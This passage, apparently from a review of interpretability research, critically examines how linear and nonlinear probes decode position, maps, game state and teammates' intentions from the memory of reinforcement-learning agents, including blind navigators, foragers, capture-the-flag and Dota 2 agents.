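Shchendrigin and colleagues ran 128 episodes for each agent and task configuration, using 96 for training and 32 for testing. Each episode of Endless T-Maze contributes many junctions, but an episode of Rune T-Maze has only one, so a probe for the correct turn in that task has about 96 training examples, each a vector of 256 numbers. If the probe's true accuracy is 0.7, a score from 32 test examples has a standard error of about 0.08. Averaging over three agents reduces this error somewhat, but some of the weak scores in Rune T-Maze may reflect too little data. By comparison, Wijmans and colleagues trained their collision probe on a million steps.

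Sometimes even splitting the data by whole episodes is not enough. In Guo and colleagues' unchanging room, for example, the objects were in the same places in the training and test episodes. Wijmans and colleagues tested in houses that neither the agent nor the probe had encountered, so memorised floor plans could not help.

### Scoring the probe

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common answer occurs. Wijmans and colleagues compared their 98% accuracy on collisions with 50% for random guessing. If the agent collided on 10% of steps, a probe that always answered "no collision" would be 90% accurate.

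Allchin corrects for this with a *recovery* score:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

Here "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If the majority is 0.70 and the probe's accuracy is 0.85, recovery is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5, so the probe closes half the gap between majority accuracy and perfect accuracy. If collisions happen on 10% of steps, the majority is 0.90, and an accuracy of 0.98 would mean a recovery of 0.08/0.10 = 0.8.

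*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracies within each class, so a probe that always gives the same answer to a two-class question scores 0.5. It can distinguish between probes that have the same recovery. With the same 70/30 split, a probe that gets every common case and half of the rare ones right has an accuracy of 0.85 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A probe that gets 85% of each class right has the same accuracy and recovery, but a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Shchendrigin and colleagues report balanced accuracy throughout.

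None of these scores checks the probabilities a probe assigns. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half. The *log-likelihood* is the average logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. With its sign reversed it becomes the *log loss*, which is lower for better probes. For the cue task after three cues, the scores are:

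| Probe's answer | Accuracy | AUC | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.406 |
| 0.896 for whichever side has more cues | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.482 |
| Posterior with its log-odds doubled | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.522 |

All three probes have the same accuracy. The second has a lower AUC because it ignores how strong the majority is, but the third is overconfident and still matches the exact posterior's AUC, because doubling the log-odds leaves the ranking unchanged. Only log loss separates the exact posterior from both other probes, so it is the natural choice for claims about beliefs.

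For numerical targets, the usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Conrad and colleagues rescaled their targets to unit variance and used an equivalent measure, one minus the mean squared error. Their score of 0.72 for the nearest aircraft corresponds to a typical error of about 0.53 standard deviations.

R² depends on how much the target varies. A typical error of half a metre gives an R² of 0.75 if positions have a standard deviation of one metre, and 0.99 if the standard deviation is five metres. Reporting the error in physical units, as *Understanding the limits of latent world models* does with centimetres and degrees, avoids this ambiguity.

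### When the agent's behaviour skews the data

A trained agent visits some situations more often than others, so a probe fitted to its own episodes may work only in the common ones. Allchin's agents had to steer a simple machine whose internal state they couldn't observe. Because a good agent tends to keep such a machine in a few favourable states, Allchin also probed the same frozen networks on episodes of random play.

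For a counter with five states, recovery fell from 0.48 on the agent's own episodes to 0.26 on random play. Of 153 other machines, ten passed a threshold of 0.5 on the agents' own episodes but failed it on random play, and four did the reverse. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the skew came mainly from how often they visited each one.

Random play, however, can lead the agent into histories that did not occur in training, where its memory may work worse than in normal use. Scores on the two kinds of data measure different things, and a gap between them is also informative.

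An agent's behaviour can also reveal the cue to a probe. An agent that has seen a left cue might drift towards the left wall. A probe could then infer the cue from the agent's current position, even if the memory no longer held the cue. One remedy is to hold the confounding variable fixed, for example by fitting a separate probe at each position.

Shchendrigin and colleagues did this for a different confounder. They wanted to know whether the agent's memory still contained the *previous* corridor's cue, but a probe might infer it from the current cue if the two were correlated in the data. They took the first step of each junction from the second corridor on, and balanced the four combinations of previous and current cue within both the training and test sets. They then fitted one probe to the cases where the current cue was left and another to those where it was right, and averaged the two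 balanced accuracies. In corridors of 50 steps, this average was 0.99 from the LSTM's hidden vector, 0.97 from the content the agent was about to write and 0.98 from the vector that fed the policy. With shuffled labels, it was 0.48 to 0.51. The current cue therefore can't explain the high accuracies, and the LSTM had kept the previous cue even though the task no longer required it.

Selecting only successful episodes can create a confounder. Suppose an agent ignored the cue and turned according to a random bit in its memory. It would succeed half the time, and in every successful episode the bit would match the correct turn. A probe restricted to those episodes would predict the correct turn with 100% accuracy, although the agent never used the cue.

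For Rune T-Maze with all three symbols, Shchendrigin and colleagues report that this restriction raised the score for the correct turn from 0.70 to 0.87 on the LSTM's hidden vector, and from 0.64 to 0.89 on the policy's input. The increase is puzzling because the same agents had a success rate of 1.00 in other episodes of the task, and if they did as well here, the restriction would have removed almost no episodes. The scores from all episodes are therefore safer evidence.

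### Lost information or a changed code

A probe fitted in one setting may fail in another because the memory has lost the information or because it encodes the information differently. Shchendrigin and colleagues fitted probes to the LSTM's hidden vector in corridors of 20 steps and applied them unchanged in corridors of 50. The probe for the current cue still scored 0.95, but the one for the previous cue fell to 0.52. A new probe fitted in the longer corridors scored 0.98 on the previous cue, so the memory still held the information but encoded it differently.

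Conrad and colleagues had to separate the same two explanations when they tested what happens after a supervisor briefly takes control of the drone. They ran pairs of episodes from the same starting conditions, one with an interruption and one without, then fitted probes on 250 pairs and tested them on another 250. For one measure, they applied the probe fitted on uninterrupted flight to the interrupted runs and subtracted an estimate of the error due to the change in encoding. For another, they compared the scores of separate probes fitted to each kind of run. By the first measure, most facts became harder to decode after an interruption, especially facts about the past, which new observations could not restore.

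## Finding position and layout in navigation agents

Navigation suits probing because a simulator provides the exact positions of the agent and the walls. Early studies looked mainly for the agent's own position. Mirowski and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, trained agents to find goals in 3D mazes and used a linear decoder to recover their location from an LSTM. Wijmans and colleagues credit Bruce and colleagues (2018) with showing that LSTMs learn to localise themselves when they learn to navigate a single environment. Dwivedi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Navigation Agents Learn About Their Environment?*, also looked for other facts, such as which nearby places the agent could reach.

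An agent trained in a single environment can store the floor plan in its network's weights, so researchers looking for the layout in the memory state need agents that navigate unfamiliar buildings.

### Grid-like units

Other studies looked for single units that resemble cells in the mammalian brain. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes two kinds of cell that together form a cognitive map. Place cells are thought to encode specific locations, while grid cells supply a coordinate system that helps an animal track its position as it moves. Each grid cell fires at many positions that form a regular lattice across the floor.

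Banino and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM on path integration, or tracking position from one's own movements, and found units with grid-like firing patterns. They also built a navigation agent that used this network, and the grid-like code helped it navigate. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) found that networks commonly learned to track position without developing grid-like units. Those units depended on particular choices about the training targets, so the researchers disputed the idea that grid cells are the natural solution to path integration.

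A network can therefore encode its position without any unit that looks like a grid cell. Probes don't need individual units to look like grid cells, because a regression can combine information from all the units. Wijmans and colleagues left open whether their agents had grid-like units.

### Navigating unseen houses without vision

Wijmans and colleagues trained agents to walk to a target in simulated copies of real buildings. At each step, the agent received the target's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to its starting point, its previous action and a signal that showed when it was close to the target. It had no camera or touch sensor. Its position was not part of the hidden state, because a noiseless sensor measured it. The agent could not observe the layout and had to discover walls by walking into them.

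The agent could move forward by 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 10 degrees, or stop. Stopping within 20 centimetres of the target earned a reward of 2.5. For all other steps, the reward was the reduction in walking distance to the target, minus 0.001. The simulator computes walking distance from the floor plan, so the reward carried some information about the layout during training. But the agent was not trained to produce a map, its network had no component designed to hold one, and it received no reward during testing.

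Training took about two billion steps in 483 buildings. Wijmans and colleagues then tested the agents on 1,008 episodes in 18 new buildings. They measured how often the agent reached the target and how direct its path was. The second measure is *success weighted by path length* (SPL):

SPL = average over episodes of S × d / max(d, l)

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d is the length of the shortest path, and l is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that reaches its target after walking 16 metres, when the shortest path is 10 metres, scores 0.625, which papers usually write as 62.5.

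| Navigator | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without vision | 95.1% | 62.9 |
| Bug algorithm with the right turns | 100% | 46.0 |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0 |

The bug algorithm, a simple rule inspired by insects, heads straight for the target, follows any wall it hits until it gets around the obstacle, and then heads for the target again. Wijmans and colleagues gave it an unfair advantage by telling it at each wall whether left or right was better. It always succeeded without a map, so a high success rate is weak evidence of mapping. The agent's 17-point lead in SPL is stronger evidence, though some of that lead could come from general knowledge of how houses are laid out.

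The trained agents also followed walls for most of an episode. To test whether this was a response to unfamiliar layouts, Wijmans and colleagues trained each agent in a single building, with coordinates that stayed the same across episodes. These agents did not follow walls and took nearly the shortest path, with an SPL of about 99, but they never reached the target in new buildings.

### How far back the agent remembers

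To find out how much history the agents needed, Wijmans and colleagues reset the memory to zero before each action and then ran the network on only the latest k observations. With k = 1, the agents almost never reached the target. Performance improved until k was about 1,000, half the maximum length of an episode. Agents walked 89 metres on average in that many steps.

The exact figure is uncertain, because a network that starts from a blank memory in the middle of a house is in a situation that never occurred in training. Agents trained with a fixed memory window of k steps did better at that k than agents whose memory was cut short after training. But even agents trained with 256 steps, the longest window Wijmans and colleagues could feasibly train with, did worse than agents with unlimited memory, so the need for a long memory is well supported.

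The agents remembered some simple, recent information, such as whether their last move had ended in a collision. When Wijmans and colleagues plotted the activity of the 10 units most useful to their collision probe in two dimensions, it formed four clusters, one for collisions, one for free forward moves and two for turns. Detecting collisions is useful for building a map, but an agent that only follows walls also needs to detect them.

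### Giving one agent's memory to another

The central experiment tests whether the memory contains information that would help someone navigate the same house again. It uses two agents, here called the explorer and the follower.

1. The explorer walks from a start S to a target T in a house it has never seen.
2. The experimenters copy the explorer's entire final memory state.
3. They place the follower at S, facing the way the explorer faced on arrival, and load the copied memory state where the follower would normally have zeros.
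4. The follower walks to T and updates the memory as it goes.

The follower has the same sensors and architecture as the explorer but its own weights. It learned by reinforcement learning over many such episodes in the training buildings, and none of its gradients reached the explorer. Both agents were tested in houses that were new to them.

The follower achieved an SPL of 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the explorer. This gap overstates the value of the memory, because the follower attempted only episodes where the explorer had succeeded. Failures count as zero, so the explorer's SPL on those episodes alone is 62.9/0.951, or about 66.

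Wijmans and colleagues also trained two control groups of followers with uninformative memory. One group started with zeros, and the other with the memory of an untrained network that had received the same observations along the explorer's path. The second group did no better than the first. Followers given the explorer's real memory beat both by 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success, so both controls had an SPL of about 72.

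| Navigator | Memory at the start | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer, all episodes | zeros | 62.9 |
| Explorer, successful episodes only | zeros | about 66 |
| Follower | zeros | about 72 |
| Follower | untrained network's memory | about 72 |
| Follower | explorer's final memory | 85.0 |

Of the 22-point gap between explorer and follower, 13 points come from the contents of the memory and about three from leaving out the failures. The remaining six can't come from the memory, since followers that started with zeros in memory gained them too. One possible source is the starting direction, because the explorer's heading on arrival gives a clue to the side from which T is accessible.

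A gain of 13 points is still large, and the untrained control makes it more convincing because followers could not learn to use the memory of a random recurrent network, even though it also retains traces of its inputs. Training on navigation made the memory useful to another agent.

The followers gained mainly by leaving out the explorer's detours. Wijmans and colleagues marked loops by hand in 216 episodes and found at least one in 62% of them. The average loop took 101 steps and covered 8.2 metres. On a measure of how much of the explorer's wandering a follower cut out, followers given the real memory scored 0.52, compared with 0.21 for those given zeros and 0.23 for those given the untrained network's memory. The real memory was equally useful for walking back from T to S.

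### A map or a route

Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agents "build and use implicit map-like representations". The experiment is stronger evidence that the agents build these representations than that they use them. It was the follower that used the explorer's memory, after training for billions of steps in an environment where reading that memory helped. Its success shows that the memory contains the information and that a policy network can use it. The explorer might have stored the same information without acting on it, like the agent in the cue task that kept all three cues and followed the last one.

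Indirect evidence suggests that the explorer did use it. The explorer navigated worse when experimenters cut off its older memories, and training shaped the memory only through reward. A more direct test would load a memory back into the policy that produced it, which avoids having to train a new reader to interpret it. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports a similar test. A recurrent navigation policy typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a solution from a cold start, but about 50 when it began with a memory state that had already settled. Jin and Jia (2025) likewise report in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* that disturbing the most informative directions in a maze agent's memory sharply harmed its navigation.

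The word "map" is also open to question. Wijmans and colleagues use it to mean a spatial representation that enables behaviour such as shortcuts. They note that this is weaker than the *cognitive map* of the neuroscientists O'Keefe and Nadel, which would let an agent reach a goal from anywhere without being told where it started. A short list of waypoints between S and T, without the detours, would also let a follower take shortcuts in both directions.

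As evidence of something richer, Wijmans and colleagues point out that followers walked through places the explorer had not visited. In episodes where the explorer had been inefficient, the follower was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the explorer's path, and 0.55 metres on the way back. But one forward move is 0.25 metres, so these distances are only about one and two moves, and a follower that walks straight between two waypoints will stray from a path that kept close to the wall. The result doesn't settle whether the memory holds a map or a route. A better test would be to send the follower to a third place that the explorer had passed on a detour.

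In another experiment, followers had to navigate with their position sensor switched off, using only the explorer's memory and their own previous actions. They often completed trips of up to 5 metres. The return trip was easier, partly because followers could make progress by turning around and walking forward.

### Decoding a floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues also tried to draw the floor plan directly from the agent's memory. They trained a decoder to label each cell of a 96-by-96 grid as open floor or not, and scored it only on cells within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent had been. The score was *intersection over union*, which is the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Over 5,000 episodes in new houses, the average score was 32.5% for the trained agents' memory and 12.5% for an untrained network's.

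These percentages look low partly because the measure is strict. If two regions of equal size share half their area, their intersection over union is only 33%, and if they share 22%, it is 12.5%. The decoded plans were therefore rough on average, though much better than the baseline.

The decoder was much more complex than a linear probe. It passed the memory through two fully connected layers and then a series of convolutional layers, which are good at learning visual patterns. Such a network, trained on hundreds of buildings, can learn what houses look like. For example, when an agent walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, even though the agent might never have touched that second wall. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the decoder needed this general knowledge and call the agent's memory "necessary but not sufficient" for predicting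 unseen space.

The untrained baseline's decoder could learn the same general knowledge, so the extra 20 points must come from something that training added to the memory. That could still be a record of the agent's path and collisions, which are the only evidence about the layout that an agent without vision gets. The decoder could have computed the layout from such a record, just as logistic regression added up the cues that the slot agent had only stored. A decoder trained on the true path and collisions would show how much of the 32.5% can be explained this way.

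Similar doubts apply to newer agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded grid maps from the activations of a language model that navigated grid worlds. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network identified 75.7% of the cells correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39.1%. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that the model encodes its environment non-linearly, but the neural network may also have computed part of the map itself. The decoded maps located the agent and the goal approximately, often marking several neighbouring cells for each, but represented walls poorly, so they would be of limited use for finding a way around an obstacle.

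### Forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues trained small neural networks, called decoders, to predict from an agent's memory how far and in which direction it had moved over the last k steps. For k = 100, the typical error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given a memory state from an unrelated episode. The errors were larger for positions on a detour than on the rest of the path, so the agents' memories preserved detours less accurately.

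Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours and that this partly explains the follower's shortcuts. Forgetting makes sense when the agent has a single target, because a dead end matters little once the agent has found a way around it. The discarded information might have been useful if the agent later had to visit a second target.

Another explanation is that detours are harder to decode, because they are unusual and a decoder with imperfect information tends to guess a typical path. It would make larger errors on detours even if the memory retained them as well as everything else. The followers' behaviour is consistent with both explanations, because a follower rewarded for short paths would skip a detour whether or not the memory contained it.

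The same kind of decoder could predict the agent's position 10 steps ahead better than chance. When predicting further ahead, it made large errors whenever the agent was about to turn back. These errors make sense, because an agent that had predicted the dead end would not have gone there.

### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan decoding with an agent that had a depth camera as well as the position sensor, and found no convincing evidence of a map. The trained network's memory scored slightly lower than the untrained network's on intersection over union (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on balanced accuracy (61.8% against 53.1%).

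The two measures disagree because a decoder can score fairly well on intersection over union by giving the more common answer nearly everywhere, while its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. The untrained memory's balanced accuracy was barely above that, so its intersection over union of 42.9% can't reflect much knowledge of the particular house. The trained memory did contain some information about the layout, but this decoder could extract little of it. The same concern applies to the agents without vision, for which Wijmans and colleagues report only intersection over union. In both cases, it would help to know the score of a decoder that marks every cell as open floor.

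Wijmans and colleagues suggest that training produces the easiest solution that works. Unlike an agent without vision, an agent that sees obstacles coming can steer around them without remembering where they are, so it has little need to develop a map. They add that a sighted agent might keep a sparser record, such as a graph of connected places, and rely on its camera for the details.

The sighted agent may instead store the layout in a form that is harder to decode. Its memory also receives features from a large image-processing network, and the layout may be mixed with them. Decoder training that was enough for one kind of agent may have been too little for the other. The two experiments also used different buildings, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

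The transplant experiment can't show whether sighted agents store a layout, because they already take nearly the shortest path and a follower would have little room to improve. Switching off the camera partway through an episode might help answer the question. An agent with a stored layout should then navigate better than one without, provided that training included such blackouts.

The sighted agents navigated more efficiently than those without vision but gave weaker evidence of a map. Whichever explanation is right, the strong results for agents without vision may not hold for navigation agents in general.

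### Foraging in large arenas

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that had to keep track of their own position, which the agents in Wijmans and colleagues' study were always given. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 cells, and the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window of it. The agent must eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Food occurs in patches that run out and slowly refill, so the agent has to move between patches and come back later. Each episode takes place in a new arena and usually ends with the agent's death.

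The agent was a GRU with 512 units. Its reward depended on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half of their maximum values. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also used an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that penalised errors in the network's estimate of its position relative to its starting point. The gradient of this loss flowed into the agent's memory, so the loss directly trained the agent to store its position there.

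Trained agents began an episode with widening loops around the starting point, then moved more directly between patches they had already found. To look for the basis of this behaviour, Simmons-Edler and colleagues used ridge regressions on the agent's memory state to predict the displacement between its present position and its position a given number of steps earlier or later. They fitted each regression on the first 75% of every episode and tested it on the rest. The predictions beat a baseline of average displacement for up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. A single regression worked across many arenas, so it can't have relied on the details of one layout. The researchers could not decode directions relative to the agent's own body.

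When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the auxiliary loss, decoding of position fell to chance. The agents also earned less reward in large arenas, though not in small ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues infer that the network did not learn to encode position from reward alone, and that the agents earned less because of this. The first inference is sound for linearly decodable position, but the regressions could have missed a non-linear code. The second is plausible, but an auxiliary loss can also help training in other ways. The agents' movement patterns changed little without the auxiliary loss, so much of the foraging behaviour did not depend on this code.

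The foragers' results probably differ from those of the agents without vision because those agents read their position from a sensor and only had to remember it, whereas a forager has to add up its own movements over hundreds of steps. Their reward also changed with every step towards or away from the target, while a forager's reward is only loosely related to its position. Other extra objectives may also help. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) cites recent evidence that map-like memories can emerge when networks learn to predict their next observations.

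### Does decoding the future show a plan?

In an article of the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the regressions' prediction of positions 50 to 100 steps ahead "a strong indicator of planning", since the agent was not explicitly trained to plan and had no explicit model of the world.

The prediction may have a simpler source. An agent near the eastern edge of an arena was probably further west earlier and will probably be further west later, because there is little room to the east. The agent's present position is therefore enough to predict past and future displacements better than average, without any record of the past or any plan.

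A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the agent's position along one axis varies around the centre of the arena, and positions Δt steps apart have a correlation of ρ. If the present position is p, the best linear prediction of the displacement to the other position is

predicted displacement = −(1 − ρ) × p

and it explains a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the variance in displacement. With ρ = 0.5, that is a quarter. The formula is the same for the past and the future.

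This would also explain why decoding of past and future positions disappeared together when Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the auxiliary loss, which had trained the network to represent only the present position. But it may not be the whole explanation, because the regressions for past and future positions gave weight to partly different units, and the overlap shrank at longer intervals. One wouldn't expect this if both regressions used only the present position. A baseline that predicts each displacement from the agent's true present position would show how much of the decoding remains to be explained by memory and planning.

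The study's behavioural evidence is more direct. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 decisions about which food patch to revisit. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and to a smaller extent avoided patches where they had met predators. The cows were out of view when the agents chose, which suggests that the agents remember something about individual patches and act on it. However, the analysis did not include the distance to each patch. Recently visited patches tend to be close by, so the agents may prefer them partly because they are nearer.

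## Finding game situations and other players in memory

The foragers seemed to remember what they had seen at each food patch. In team games, much of the hidden state is where other players are, what they are carrying and where they are going. Researchers have used probes to find all of this in agents' networks, but such results are easy to overrate, because a probe can often predict what a player will do from something visible at that moment, such as where the player is standing. It can also use the agent's own plan. If two players have to end up in different places, for example, knowing where one is going helps to predict where the other will go.

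### Capture the flag from pixels

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. A player scores by taking the opposing team's flag and carrying it home while their own team's flag is at base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their own base. A tagged flag carrier drops the flag, which is then "stray" until someone touches it. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins.

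Each agent received an 84-by-84-pixel image from its own viewpoint 15 times a second. The maps were randomly generated, so an agent could not rely on a memorised layout. Thirty agents trained together for about 450,000 games, playing as one another's teammates and opponents.

The agent's memory had two LSTMs, one updating at every step and the other every few steps, along with an external memory. Each agent also had its own reward weights for 13 game events, such as picking up a flag. An evolutionary process adjusted these weights to make the agents win more often. The trained agents won more games than strong human players.

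### Two hundred questions about the game

Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether the agent's memory contained the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, each asked at five points in time, from 20 frames before the present to 20 frames after it. The resulting 200 features included whether the agent was carrying a flag, whether it had recently seen its teammate and whether it was about to enter the opponents' base. The game engine supplied the true answers. For each feature, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the memory states of the two LSTMs, using 4.5 million game situations. They balanced the yes and no answers so that the rarer one counted as much as the more common one, and tested each probe on episodes not used to fit it.

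The paper defines an agent as having knowledge of a feature if a linear probe can decode it from the agent's memory "with sufficient accuracy", but gives no numerical threshold. By this definition, the unread-slots agent in the cue task would count as knowing about cues it never used, because a probe could decode them from its memory.

In the best-known result, a probe for whether both flags were stray had an area under the ROC curve of 91% for the trained agent and 70% for a baseline agent. Jaderberg and colleagues give this as an example of how well their agent encoded facts about the past. They also probed saved versions of the agent to see when each kind of knowledge appeared. Knowledge of the agent's own base appeared first, then knowledge of the opponents' base and of picking up the flag, and later knowledge of tagging and the teammate's situation.

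The gap between 91% and 70% doesn't measure the effect of training, because the baseline was also a trained agent. It had a single LSTM, played only against copies of itself and used the game's standard points as its reward. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. The difference in reward may matter more than it seems, because the main agent received its previous reward as an input. Its reward scheme started with a non-zero weight on all 13 events, while the standard points gave zero for seven of them, including being tagged while carrying the flag and an opponent picking up a flag. The main agent's input could therefore contain information about events that didn't affect the baseline's reward. Jaderberg and colleagues also probed an untrained version of the main agent, which is a better comparison for measuring what training added.

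The questions about the past and the future also cover only twenty frames. That is 1.3 seconds if a frame is one of the agent's steps, or a third of a second if it is one of the game's own frames. An agent about to enter the opponents' base can probably already see the entrance, so predicting its arrival needs no long-term plan.

Some of the facts, such as the status of the flags, were visible to every player on the screen, so a probe might find them in the memory simply because the agent had just seen them. Comparing this probe with one on the current image would show how much the memory adds. The teammate's position a second ago, or whether the agent recently saw an opponent, is a better test of memory because the current image may no longer show it.

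Jaderberg and colleagues say this knowledge emerged "purely through RL-based training". They did not train the agents on any of the 200 features, but they did use two auxiliary losses, one for predicting reward and one for learning to control changes in the pixels. The result therefore doesn't show what the agents would have learned from the game reward alone.

### A unit for the teammate's flag

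The agent eventually represented some facts with a single unit each. For example, one unit was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 games, this information was still spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games a single unit carried it.

To find such units, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 episodes and looked for the unit that best predicted each fact with a single threshold. They called a unit distinctly selective if this rule was right on more than 97% of the 450,000 steps. The main agent had four such units and the baseline had two. For facts that are true on fewer than 3% of steps, a rule that always predicts "no" would pass this test. This flaw is unlikely to explain the teammate unit, since these agents captured flags often.

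They also calculated how sensitive some of these units were to each pixel. One unit, which signalled whether an opponent held a flag, was first sensitive to the opponent carrying it. After the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, the unit was sensitive to the information displayed on the screen. This supports the suspicion that the decoded facts came partly from the display.

After the agent had found the entrances to both bases, it mostly retrieved entries in its external memory that it had stored at those entrances. Across 1,000 new maps, it did this more than it would have by retrieving entries from random places it had visited. Unlike a probe's score, this shows which entries the agent's own network retrieved, but it does not show what they contained or whether they changed the agent's actions.

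Jaderberg and colleagues did not test whether changing a decoded fact in the memory would change the agent's actions, for example by switching on the teammate unit while the teammate had no flag. They also did not compare the memory with an exact belief, which nobody could compute for a game this complex. They could still have checked whether facts a probe rated 70% likely were true 70% of the time, after correcting for the balancing of the answers, which distorts a probe's probabilities for rare facts.

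The journal version, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Science*. DeepMind's accompanying post, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), *Capture the Flag*, describes two additions since the preprint, both about how well the agents played rather than what their memory contained. The first tested agents that saw the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human players won only 21% of the time against them. The second extended the work to the full game of Quake III Arena.

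### Where teammates are heading

An agent can often see a teammate's current situation, but it has to infer the teammate's intention. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) studied three agents that had to cover three landmarks on a flat surface without colliding. Each agent saw its own velocity and the positions of all the agents and landmarks, but not which landmark each of the others would choose. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory, so the agent had to infer the others' intentions from its current observation alone.

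Matiisen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which landmark each agent would cover at the end of the 25-step episode. The first results were misleadingly good because the agents had learned to favour particular landmarks. In one training run, one agent took the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a probe could predict its choice almost perfectly by always naming that landmark. To weaken these preferences, the researchers changed the order of the agents in every training episode.

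With this change, probes on the first hidden layer predicted the other agents' landmarks with 50% to 70% accuracy. In the extended version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), accuracy was 55% to 80% and rose during the episode. Probes on the raw observation and on the agent's action stayed close to the 33% expected by chance. The second layer was less informative than the first, perhaps because it was closer to the agent's choice of action.

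The observation must have contained the information despite its low score, because the network had no other input. A linear probe can't calculate which landmark is closest to an agent, but a layer of nonlinear units can make this easier to read. The researchers suggest that the probes may have beaten chance at the first step because agents tend to go to the nearest landmark. By the last step, the other agents had usually arrived, so their "intention" was their position. A baseline that predicts the nearest landmark for each agent would show whether the network contained anything more.

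A probe might also draw on the agent's own plan. If the agents always ended up at three different landmarks, a probe that could read only the agent's own target could rule out that landmark and guess between the other two, and it would be right 50% of the time. The agents often failed to spread out this way, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. Still, a score of 50% or 55% is weak evidence that a network represents its teammates' intentions. A probe would need information about the teammates themselves to score 80%, though their positions may be enough.

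Matiisen and colleagues also tested whether the agents adapted to their teammates. They paired each trained agent with two scripted agents that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. The agent with the strong favourite completed the team's task in 78% of episodes when its favourite was free, but in only 5% and 2% when the free landmark was one of the other two. On average, agents with standard training succeeded 55.2% of the time with their usual partners and 31.0% with scripted ones. For agents trained with the changing order, the figures were 43.0% and 40.4%.

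An agent that acted on its teammates' intentions should have gone to the free landmark, but the agents with strong favourites mostly did not. The agents trained with the changing order did better, which suggests that they responded to where the others were going, though they may have done so without using the information that the probe read.

The 2022 version points out that an agent needs to know only whether its own landmark will be free, not which landmark each teammate will take. A probe for each teammate's exact target therefore tests for more knowledge than the task requires. A fairer probe would predict whether anyone else was heading for the agent's own target.

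### Plans and enemy attacks in Dota 2

*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) looked much further into the future. OpenAI Five was a team of five agents that played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters try to invade each other's base. Games last about 40 minutes on average, but each agent's LSTM was trained with gradients sent back through only 2.1 seconds of play. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, it was hard to tell whether an agent planned to attack a tower or was only trying to do as much damage as possible over the next few seconds.

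Raiman and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict future events from the LSTM's memory state. The targets included places the character would reach, kills and deaths, enemy buildings it would destroy, and its own team's buildings that the enemy would destroy. For an event T steps in the future, the training label was

γ^T, with γ = 1 − 1/900

The label is therefore close to 1 just before the event and falls towards 0 for events far in the future. At about 7.5 steps per second, an event one minute away has a label of about 0.6. The training data came in slices of 34 seconds, so many events fell outside the slice. For these, the researchers used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice to estimate what came after it, as is commonly done when training value functions in reinforcement learning.

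In tests on 1,000 games between copies of the agent, the decoders could predict attacks on buildings 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Predictions of the agent's own objectives reached their best level after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while those of the enemy's objectives kept improving until training ended at 56,000 versions.

Raiman and colleagues call this evidence of planning, and some examples fit that description. In a game against the human world champions, the decoder predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In another game, the decoder stopped predicting an attack on a tower once an enemy came to defend it. But a good commentator could make similar predictions by watching the characters' positions and the state of the buildings. Raiman and colleagues did not train a decoder on the agent's observations for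 comparison, so their decoder may have inferred the future from a description of the present in the agent's memory. Their decoders were nonlinear, which makes such inference easier.

The results for the enemy's objectives are more informative in one respect, because the agent's own plan doesn't determine those objectives. But the test opponents had learned the same strategy as the agent, so anything that predicted the agent's own attacks could also help predict the enemy's. Games against unfamiliar opponents would be a better test of whether the memory tracks what other players intend. Raiman and colleagues examined the games against human champions only through examples.

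### A partner's private goal

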